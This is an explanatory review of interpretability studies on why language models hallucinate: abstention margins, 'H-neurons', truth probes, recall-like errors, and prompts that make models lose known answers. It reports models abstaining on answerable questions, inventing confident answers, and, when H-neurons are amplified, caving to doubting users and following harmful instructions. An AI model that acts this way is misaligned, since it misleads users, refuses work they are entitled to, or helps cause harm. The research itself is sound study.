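A positive margin means the model favours answering, and a negative one means it favours abstaining. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of +3.25. At temperature 1, its most likely answering token would be $e^{3.25}$, or about 26, times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. The researchers used greedy decoding throughout, so no random draw caused the error, though sampling might occasionally have produced an abstention.

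They tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Half of the questions were unanswerable. The table shows the results averaged over the ten models.

| Benchmark | Why some questions are unanswerable | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions with a margin favouring an answer | Answerable questions with a margin favouring abstention |
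|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 0.789 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The accompanying passage doesn't give the answer | 0.786 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A necessary document is missing | 0.858 | 10% | 42% |
| All | | 0.811 | 27% | 29% |

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model and benchmark. Its sign also matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as an answer and then changed course.

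The models abstained on answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones, so they had no general bias towards answering, but on MuSiQue they abstained far too often.

Answering an unanswerable question isn't always a hallucination either. One question in KUQ is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered that data sharing and patient engagement could. The benchmark counts this answer as an error because the question is an open research problem, but it is overconfident rather than clearly false.

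One SQuAD question was about whose key figures had returned to the Scottish Parliament, although the passage said that many of Labour's had not. Ministral 3B generated "Labour's key figures did not return," which agrees with the passage and corrects the question's premise. It still counted as an error because it doesn't begin with an abstention token. The researchers got similar results with lists of 24 and 36 abstention tokens, but a longer list wouldn't solve this problem.

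### Locating the components

Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin can be split into their separate contributions. Let $c_k$ be the output of component $k$ at the last position of the prompt, and let $d$ be the direction that raises the logit of the top answering token relative to the top abstaining token. The component's contribution is $v_k = d \cdot c_k$, and

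$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

where $\kappa$ covers the small remainder from the input embedding and bias terms. (The calculation treats the model's final normalisation step as fixed.) In the multiple sclerosis example, the MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.27, more than the whole margin of +7.94.

A component that contributes a lot on one question may not matter in general, so Nguyen and colleagues gave 72 to 87 promising components in each model a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

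They then continued the training in two versions, one that pushed all the gates open and one that pushed them all closed. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open when pushed closed, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed when pushed open. Most of the other gates opened or closed as pushed, so the researchers treated their components as irrelevant.

They repeated this ten times per model and kept the components that received the same label at least eight times. These made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of all components, with a median of 5.2%, and about a quarter of them were MLPs. The contributions of the kept components alone gave the right sign for the margin on 88% of test questions.

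Nguyen and colleagues describe a pattern in which models build up a bias towards answering and then correct it too little. Through the first 80% of the layers, contributions favoured answering even on unanswerable questions that the model eventually declined. The total then fell sharply on those questions. On questions the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to change the outcome.

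The commitment-promoting components also tended to come earlier in the model. In the three models for which the researchers report the difference in average position, it was 2%, 13% and 14% of the model's depth.

The two labels can mislead because they depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. In the researchers' example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The method labels it abstention-promoting even though it favours answering in both cases.

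### Removing and amplifying the components

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of test questions changed from an abstention to an answer, and only 3.4% changed the other way. If these components mainly pushed a model to answer, removing them should have made it abstain more. Removing them also lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. The commitment-promoting components probably help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and without them it answers both.

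Removing the abstention-promoting components led to more answers overall, but two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, account for the increase. Across all ten models, 17.1% of questions changed from an abstention to an answer and 7.8% changed the other way. In the other eight models, about 9% changed in each direction.

The researchers also amplified the components by up to three times, with results closer to what the labels predict.

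| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each intervention reduced one kind of error and increased the other by about the same amount. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) explains this trade-off with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. A model can hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge (poor sensitivity) or because it answers too readily (a liberal criterion). Amplifying these components seems to have changed how readily the models answered without improving their ability to recognise unanswerable questions.

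Amplifying the commitment-promoting components much more strongly almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but even a thousandfold amplification of the abstention-promoting components left the model answering many unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components are too weak to guarantee an abstention by themselves. However, a model broken by such large changes would nearly always begin its reply with one of the many thousands of tokens outside the list of 17, which the researchers' measure would count as an answer.

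### A small network that decides when to abstain

The researchers then trained a small neural network to use the contributions of the selected components to decide whether a question was answerable. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin. The share of answerable questions that were declined also fell, from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two benchmarks that they had not used in training, the gain was 6.9 points.

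A network trained on the same number of random components did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. But part of the gain came from choosing a better cut-off. The researchers tuned the network's cut-off on labelled questions and left the margin's at zero, which was too cautious for MuSiQue. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, still rose from 0.782 to 0.864. An existing detector that uses the model's full activations reached 79.2% accuracy, only two points below the new network.

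Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.53 on these questions, partly because repeated abstentions all mean the same thing and so have entropy as low as repeated correct answers.

### Whether models fail to act on uncertainty

The network's success shows that the activations contain information about answerability that the models don't fully use. Galeone and colleagues found a larger gap in Gemma 2 2B, which made up answers about roughly 70% of invented entities even though their probe detected such entities perfectly. The angle between the direction they used to detect invented entities and the one that promotes refusal words can't explain why Gemma answered. It was about 83 degrees, so the two directions overlapped little, but it was similar in Llama 3.2 1B, which refused every question about an invented entity in a small test.

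Other models do use their uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence by the probability it gave its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty or topic of the question did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

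Abstaining on more than half of the questions only slightly raised the share of GPT-4o's answers that were correct, from 63.7% to 69.1%.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. It abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. The vectors they added were at most 6% as long as the residual stream vector, far smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used to make Gemma 2 refuse. But Kumaran and colleagues built their vectors by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was slight, so the vectors may have acted partly on the abstention option itself rather than on confidence in the answer.

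Whether a model uses its confidence to decide when to abstain also depends on the prompt. The researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases they then tried, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

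A failure to act on uncertainty can't explain a model's confident errors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out that better-calibrated confidence doesn't fix a model's mistaken picture of the world. If a model has learned the wrong birthplace for someone, it may have no uncertainty to act on. Nguyen and colleagues exclude such errors from their study, which covers only unanswerable questions.

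### Neurons that predict wrong answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the source of wrong answers to answerable questions. It examines neurons, the individual units inside a model's MLPs, and calls those that predict hallucinations "H-neurons".

The researchers first sampled ten answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without ever saying it didn't know. Requiring ten wrong answers excluded most errors due to sampling noise, because a model that usually favoured the right answer would rarely miss it ten times in a row.

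The researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP's total output while the model was writing the words containing the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from these measurements, with a penalty that reduced most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, which contributed more when the answer was wrong, were called H-neurons. Gemma 3 4B had roughly 35 of them among its approximately 348,000 neurons.

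The table gives the classifier's accuracy on new answers, half of which were wrong. The figures in brackets are for classifiers trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Share of neurons selected | Trivia | Biomedicine | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
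| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The H-neurons predicted errors better than random neurons in every case except Llama 3.1 8B's answers about invented entities, where they did worse than chance. Random neurons also predicted errors on trivia better than chance, so some information about errors is spread widely through the models.

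The classifier also seems to pick a few representatives from larger groups of similar neurons. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. The activity of 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked that of neurons the classifier had left out. When they resampled the training data and searched again, the selection changed considerably.

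Gao and colleagues give two reasons to think that H-neurons arise in pretraining. First, classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, with AUROCs above 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. Second, in most of the models, post-training changed the weights of H-neurons less than those of other neurons.

### Falsehood or compliance

Gao and colleagues think that H-neurons represent a tendency to comply with requests, even at the expense of truth or safety, rather than falsehood itself. On this view, a model that invents an answer is giving the user what the question seems to demand. To test this, they multiplied the activity of H-neurons in the chat models by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance:

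- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers;
- accepting false information in a passage supplied with the question;
- replacing a correct answer with a wrong one after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?";
- following harmful instructions.

All four generally increased as the researchers amplified the neurons and decreased as they suppressed them. For each unit added to the scaling factor, compliance rose by about 3.0 percentage points on average in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The trend wasn't perfectly regular. For example, as the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B gave in to doubtful users more often at first, then less often.

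Accepting a false passage isn't always a fault, since users often want an answer based on the text they supply. The other three results fit the compliance explanation better. If the neurons represented only the falsehood of a factual answer, it would be unclear why they affect whether a model follows harmful instructions.

If the neurons caused factual errors, suppressing them should also have made models more accurate. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested this with three models and six subjects, including trivia, law, science and code. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activity had a similarly small effect, so their activity could be used to predict errors but did not noticeably cause them.

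Cavus and colleagues found the opposite of the expected effect. Suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Unlike the original test, theirs included neurons with negative weights, which contribute more to correct answers. They also didn't check whether the suppression had made the model worse in general.

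The evidence therefore better supports the view that these neurons promote compliance than the view that they promote falsehood, but it doesn't show that a tendency to comply causes ordinary factual errors. The evidence about pretraining doesn't settle this either, because it shows that the neurons predict errors in base models, whereas Gao and colleagues tested compliance only in chat models. Post-training might have given the neurons their effect on compliance by changing the components around them, even if the neurons' own weights changed little.

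Alternatively, the classifier, like other probes, may have learned to detect obscure subjects rather than errors. This would also explain why suppressing the neurons doesn't correct the answers.

The neurons that predict errors also differ between subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 when tested on the subject they were trained on, but 0.563 when tested on a different subject. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between their three sets of questions, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868, probably because all three asked for facts. Vaddi and Vaddi's tests also included moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. In one of their models, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of only 0.210 on moral questions, so the activity that accompanied errors in code tended to accompany correct moral answers. Some of these tests used few questions, but a general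 signal of falsehood should not reverse between subjects.

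## Whether internal activations distinguish true answers from false ones

The neurons that predict wrong answers may only detect obscure subjects. The same doubt applies to the claim, made in a larger body of research, that a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, including false ones the model has just written. If the claim is right, the model contained information that could have prevented some hallucinations, so those hallucinations are neither sampling noise nor simple gaps in knowledge.

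### The first truth probes

The claim that internal activations distinguish true answers from false ones goes back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They argued that a model has to keep track of truth to predict text. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" will often go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to the other planets. A model that distinguishes the true statement from the false one will predict the next words better.

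To test this, they collected 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by replacing the correct value with another from the same table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They then ran the statements through two open models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and used the activations of a single layer to train a small neural network to tell true from false. The network was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

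At the best layer, the probe was right 71% of the time for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. With activations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, the same kind of probe reached only 54%, so the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true. OPT's own probabilities were a poor indicator of truth. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", while the probe gave the first statement a 3% chance of being true and the second a 62% chance.

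A model may write something that its activations mark as false because of an unlucky draw or because its early words lead into a false sentence. Azaria and Mitchell also point to the number of ways a statement can be worded. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the truth, split evenly among four wordings that begin differently, and 30% to a falsehood with only one wording. Each true wording has a probability of 15%, so greedy decoding picks the falsehood, while sampling would usually produce the truth.

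The probe did less well on sentences that OPT had generated. Azaria and Mitchell had the model produce 245 factual statements with greedy decoding, and about half were true. The probe's accuracy was at most 64%, and its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true, which suggests that it did so for any plausible sentence. Using some of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. Some of the labels were debatable. For example, the human judges marked the claim that Lima gets one hour of sunshine a day as false, but Azaria and Mitchell say it is true in winter.

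### Reading the tokens that carry the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, argued that probes distinguish true answers from false ones better when they read the tokens that state the answer. In the response "Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize, was born in Queens, as far as I know", only the word "Queens" determines whether the answer is correct. A probe on the last token reads activations from several words later, when the model is already predicting something else.

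Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. They used the model's own answers to questions with known solutions, marked each answer right or wrong, and recorded the activations at the tokens that would change that mark if replaced. The probes detected errors considerably better from these tokens than from the end of the question or the end of the answer.

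The same study also found evidence against a general truth signal. A probe trained on one task often did better than chance on another, but mostly no better than a method that used only the model's logits. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways that depend on the task. The neurons that Vaddi and Vaddi studied are consistent with this conclusion, since they predicted errors well on some subjects and poorly on others.

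Orgad and colleagues also sampled answers to each question repeatedly and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. The model always answered some questions correctly, kept giving the same wrong answer to some, and gave two competing answers or many different ones to others. Probes could predict the pattern from the activations, but on trivia questions a consistently wrong answer was among the hardest patterns to predict. This weakness matters because semantic entropy misses the same errors.

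They then used a probe to choose among the sampled answers. To one question about a Welsh town, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. The probe picked Blaenavon. Here the model's probabilities favoured the error, and the right answer appeared only through an unlikely draw. Overall, choosing by probe helped most on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

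It is tempting to say that the model knew the answer was Blaenavon. But the probe could only pick that answer after a draw had produced it, and it had learned from thousands of other answers what correct ones look like in the activations. The case shows that the activations contained something that favoured Blaenavon once the name was on the page. It doesn't show that the model could have retrieved the name reliably. (Models can also lose access to a known answer when the prompt changes, but here the prompt stayed the same.)

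### Harder tests and larger models

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got almost identical results, including 83% accuracy for Llama 2. But they suspected that random swaps had made the false statements too easy to spot, such as one that zebras fly to get around. They replaced such statements with falsehoods to which the model assigned about the same probability as the truth, and dropped facts that the model seemed not to have learned. Accuracy at the same layer fell to between 74% and 77%.

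A harder test used only trivia questions that the model had answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. Probes trained on answers to questions from all but one quiz website, then tested on the remaining site, averaged between 56% and 59% accuracy for both models, regardless of layer.

In this design, each question contributes about as many right answers as wrong ones, so detecting obscure subjects or difficult questions hardly improves a probe's accuracy. The probe has to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, and these probes could barely do so. However, the test includes only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, where any signal of truth is probably weakest. OPT and Llama 2 are also old and small.

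More recent studies report much better results. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) tested probes on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes' AUROC was about 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.96 to 0.98 for models with 70 billion parameters. On HaluEval, another benchmark, it was 0.96 at 8 billion parameters and hardly rose in larger models.

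*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also found that linear probes could separate true answers from false ones in three models stored at reduced precision. The probes scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on TruthfulQA and at least 0.997 on HaluEval's factual questions. A more complex probe improved these scores by at most 0.01, so the linear probes captured nearly all of whatever signal it could find.

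A score of 0.997 is suspiciously high. HaluEval supplies the answers, and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so a probe can do well by detecting their length or style. The study also found that comparing a model's own repeated answers did no better than chance on HaluEval. We would expect this if the model didn't write the answers being tested, because the variation in its own answers depends on the question and would be the same whether the supplied answer was right or wrong.

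TruthfulQA also comes with ready-made answers. When Servedio and colleagues used its questions but had the models write the answers, their probes did about as badly as on trivia. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the source of the answers probably matters more than the size of the model. Larger models seem slightly easier to probe, but high scores on supplied answers don't show whether a probe can catch these models' own repeated errors.

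### Errors that look like recall

In October 2025, Cheang and colleagues argued that probes sometimes work and sometimes fail because activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true. They therefore divided errors into those associated with the subject and those that are not.

In their example of an unassociated error, a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". When a model recalls a fact, its early layers build up information about the person at the name's position, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. For an unfamiliar name like Johnston's, there is little information to carry. In Llama 3 8B, the activation vectors at such names were up to about 5% shorter than for correct answers, and less information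 moved from the name to the end of the prompt, where the activations depended mostly on the wording that all the prompts shared. The model spread its probability over many possible answers, so Johnston's birthplace is a case much like Kalai's birthday.

When a model makes the associated error of saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago (he was born in Honolulu), each step works as it does in true recall. The name activates plenty of information, attention carries it forward, and the model gives one answer a high probability. It has retrieved a real connection between Obama and Chicago, but used it to answer a question about his birthplace. (Cheang and colleagues assume in their example that he studied in Chicago, but he taught there.)

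The experiment covered people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth; the birthplaces above are only illustrations. Cheang and colleagues trained a separate detector to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers for each detector. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
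|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Mistral 7B gave similar results. The probe on the last token scored 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones.

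Page views require no access to the model, yet they detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe, so much of what a probe detects could be the obscurity of the subject. For associated errors, which mostly concern well-known people, page views were useless and the probes lost most of their advantage.

An overall score can hide this weakness because only about 16% of Llama's errors were associated with the subject. A single probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would still score about 0.89 over all errors, but it would perform worst on the famous subjects that people probably ask about most.

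The same overlap would explain why refusal training worked poorly on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline only the questions that had led to unassociated errors. The trained model also declined 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% it declined among questions Llama had previously answered correctly.

Some of the resemblance follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if it depended heavily on attention to the name, so it had to resemble recall in at least that respect. They acknowledge this, and point out that changing the activations at the name or at the last token also affects associated errors and correct answers alike. This support is useful but not fully independent, because information from the name reaches the last token through attention.

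A probe still found some difference between associated errors and correct answers (AUROC 0.69), even though the two groups overlapped almost completely in plots of the last token's activations. Groups can overlap in most directions and still differ along one. It is unclear what this difference reflects, and it is far too small to rely on.

### How far the two sides disagree

The two studies agree on a good deal, despite their titles. Orgad and colleagues found that consistently wrong answers were hard to predict and that probes transferred poorly between tasks. We would expect both results if probes mostly detect recall. An associated error gives the model one strong candidate, so it should tend to recur across samples, and the link between recall and truth should vary by task.

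The remaining disagreement is over cases like Blaenavon, in which a probe ranks a rare right answer above a common wrong one. The question's obscurity can't explain that ranking, since both answers were to the same question. Perhaps the name Blaenavon fitted the details of the question better, and the activations reflected that. This would still be a signal of association, but one specific enough to be useful. Servedio and colleagues' results suggest that such signals are usually weak.

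*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more concrete reason for the poor transfer. Sun, Lu and colleagues sorted the features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups by the tasks that activated them, and labelled each group with its apparent function. They then compared true and false answers on TruthfulQA and on NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions.

On TruthfulQA, false answers came with more activity in groups that seem to look up facts, such as one labelled "Country Identification", and less in groups that seem to check claims. The model apparently retrieved a common association without checking it. On NQ-Open, false answers came with less activity in several of the lookup groups and weaker coordination between them. Here the model apparently failed to combine the facts it needed.

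"Country Identification" was therefore more active in false answers about misconceptions but in true answers to direct questions. A probe trained on NQ-Open to use this activity as evidence of truth would make errors on TruthfulQA.

The labels are interpretations, and the subject matter could explain some of these differences. For instance, "Country Identification" would be more active in false answers if the model got questions about countries wrong more often than other TruthfulQA questions. Sun and colleagues' interventions partly ease this concern, because strengthening the groups linked to true answers and suppressing those linked to false ones improved accuracy on both sets of questions and on a third, medical set, in models of two sizes.

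They also built a detector from these patterns. Its AUROC averaged 0.68 over six benchmarks for Gemma 2 2B and 0.84 for the 9-billion-parameter chat version, better than ordinary probes on the same tests. The larger model had also been post-trained, so its size may not explain its higher score.

Probes can also fail when statements are reworded, which should not happen if they detect a representation of truth itself. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and tested them on altered versions of those statements. It concluded that the separation between true and false depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to text the model has seen before.

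It is unclear why probes do so well on TruthfulQA's ready-made answers and so badly on associated errors, since common misconceptions are learned associations too. Style may be part of the explanation. Another possible explanation is that many texts call popular myths false, which gives a model information about their truth as well as their popularity. Far fewer texts deny that some politician's father had a particular name. If so, some activations may reflect what people have written about the truth of a claim, and probes would be most reliable on falsehoods that are already famous.

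### Whether models are indifferent to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the idea that a model's false statements are hallucinations. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean statements made without caring whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models are designed to produce text that looks truthful and have no concern for whether it is true. On this view, a false statement is not a malfunction, because the model produces true statements in the same way.

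In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt's definition also requires the bullshitter to deceive people about what he is doing. That seems to require an intention, and a published correction to the paper (2024) repeats that its authors are not confident that chatbots have intentions. They therefore distinguish two senses of "bullshit" and insist only on the weaker one, which requires indifference to truth but no intention to deceive.

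If probes show that a model's activations differ between true and false statements, something in the model tracks the truth, at least roughly. The model could still produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because a bullshitter may know the facts without letting them influence what he says.

Azaria and Mitchell's argument explains how a model can track truth without using that information to write true statements. It may track truth because doing so helps it predict text, and some text is false. When it continues a conspiracy theorist's blog, the same information could help it predict the blogger's false claims. The Blaenavon case fits the charge that models are indifferent to truth, since whatever information favoured the right answer had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

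Evidence that a model isn't indifferent to truth has to show that the information in its activations about whether an answer is true pushes its answers towards the truth. Sun and colleagues' interventions come close, because changing groups of features linked to true answers made the model more accurate. Kumaran and colleagues found that steering a model's confidence changed how often it abstained. However, both experiments altered the activations artificially, and a model can be confident but wrong, for example because it links Obama with Chicago.

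Behaviour gives better evidence than probes do about whether a model is indifferent to truth. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference. But it guessed when told to, so an instruction easily overrode whatever regard for truth its training had produced.

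## Known answers lost when the prompt changes

GPT-5-mini guessed far more often when a note told it to, mostly on questions it couldn't answer. A change of prompt can also make a model give a false answer to a question it normally gets right. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measured how often this happens in three open base models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

### Deciding what a model knows

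The researchers used about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They gave each model three sample questions with answers, then had it answer every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an answer as known if all six attempts matched the reference answer exactly, and as unknown if none did.

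By this test, about two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers and a third of the Natural Questions answers counted as known. Only 3% to 5% of the questions fell between known and unknown, and the researchers left these out.

Six correct answers are good evidence that a model knows the answer, but six failures are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another wording might have brought out the right answer. If it did, Kim and colleagues' definition would count the answer as known.

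### Four kinds of prompt

The researchers then put the questions to the models again after one of four kinds of introduction:

- ordinary instructions, such as a request to answer clearly and factually;
- instructions that stress truthfulness;
- personas, such as a hesitant person asking for help with "really tough questions";
- a story in which Alice, a clever student, puts the questions to Bob, a weaker one who needs only half marks to pass. This text also contains deliberate typing errors, such as "guss" for "guess".

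The table shows the share of known answers that became false.

| Model and questions | Ordinary | Truthful | Persona | Weak student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
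| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% |

The story about Bob caused more errors than ordinary instructions, but only by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and 1.9 to 3.3 on Natural Questions. Most of the errors occurred even with harmless prompts. Asking for the truth didn't help. Llama normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox". After a similar instruction, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

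The new prompts contained one sample question instead of three, which could have caused some of these errors regardless of the instructions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the typing errors from that of the story around them.

Different prompts made the same model lose different answers. Of the questions that a model failed under at least one of two kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% failed under both. The overlap between two models was smaller, at 9% to 16%. If the models' errors had been independent, that overlap would have been about 2% to 7%, so a few questions seem to be fragile for several models.

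Llama and Mistral produced these two errors under greedy decoding, so sampling noise can't explain them. The meaning of the prompt doesn't explain them well either, since a request for accuracy gives no reason to choose foxes over bears. The added words probably changed the activations in ways that had little to do with what the words mean, and on some questions that was enough to rank a false answer first.

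### Knowledge and certainty

Simhi and colleagues classify errors by whether the model has learned the right answer and whether it gives the wrong one with high certainty. The table illustrates the four cases with the question about Greenland and made-up probabilities.

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | "Certainty misalignment": it normally says "polar bear", but after a new prompt it gives "Arctic fox" a probability of 90% | "Uninformed guess": it has learned a false association and gives "reindeer" a probability of 90% |
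| Low certainty | "Hesitation": after a new prompt, "Arctic fox" leads "polar bear" by 35% to 33% | "Informed hedging": it spreads its probability over a dozen animals and names one of them |

DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai belong in the bottom right-hand cell. (The name "informed hedging" is misleading, because the model has no information and states its answer as fact.)

The researchers focused on the top-left cell. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which limits how many errors are classed as certain.

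Across six models, including chat versions, 9% to 43% of the errors on known answers were made with certainty. The table gives the figures for Mistral.

| Measure of certainty | Base model, TriviaQA | Base model, Natural Questions | Chat model, TriviaQA | Chat model, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of first token | 18% | 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Gap to the runner-up | 18% | 42% | 22% | 27% |
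| Semantic entropy | 11% | 20% | 23% | 31% |

On Natural Questions, ordinary prompts made the base model get about 9% of its known answers wrong, and roughly 2% to 4% of its known answers became confident errors. These confident errors are a small share, but a user would have no warning of them. Gemma 2 27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9B version. Kim and colleagues also found high confidence in wrong answers on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, but they did not limit their test to known facts.

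Training a model for chat seems to make its confidence less informative. The base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its errors, while the chat version assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its errors.

Confident errors also recurred across prompts more than other errors did. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two kinds of ordinary prompt overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for randomly chosen errors. This suggests that certain questions are prone to confident errors and that these errors aren't just accidents of a single prompt.

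Some of these errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong because their wording didn't match the reference exactly. A model could give such an answer confidently every time. The researchers checked 40 errors by hand and found one such case, so this probably explains only a small part of the result.

### Remedies for different kinds of error

Semantic entropy misses a model's confident errors because the model tends to repeat them. Simhi and colleagues measured how many confident errors on known facts were caught by several methods for deciding when a model should abstain. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer caught the fewest, methods based on certainty caught more, and probes on the activations caught the most. Training a probe on extra examples of confident errors improved the results by only 1% to 5%.

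Certainty-based methods do poorly in this comparison partly because the researchers had selected the errors for high certainty. That selection doesn't explain why the reflective prompts failed.

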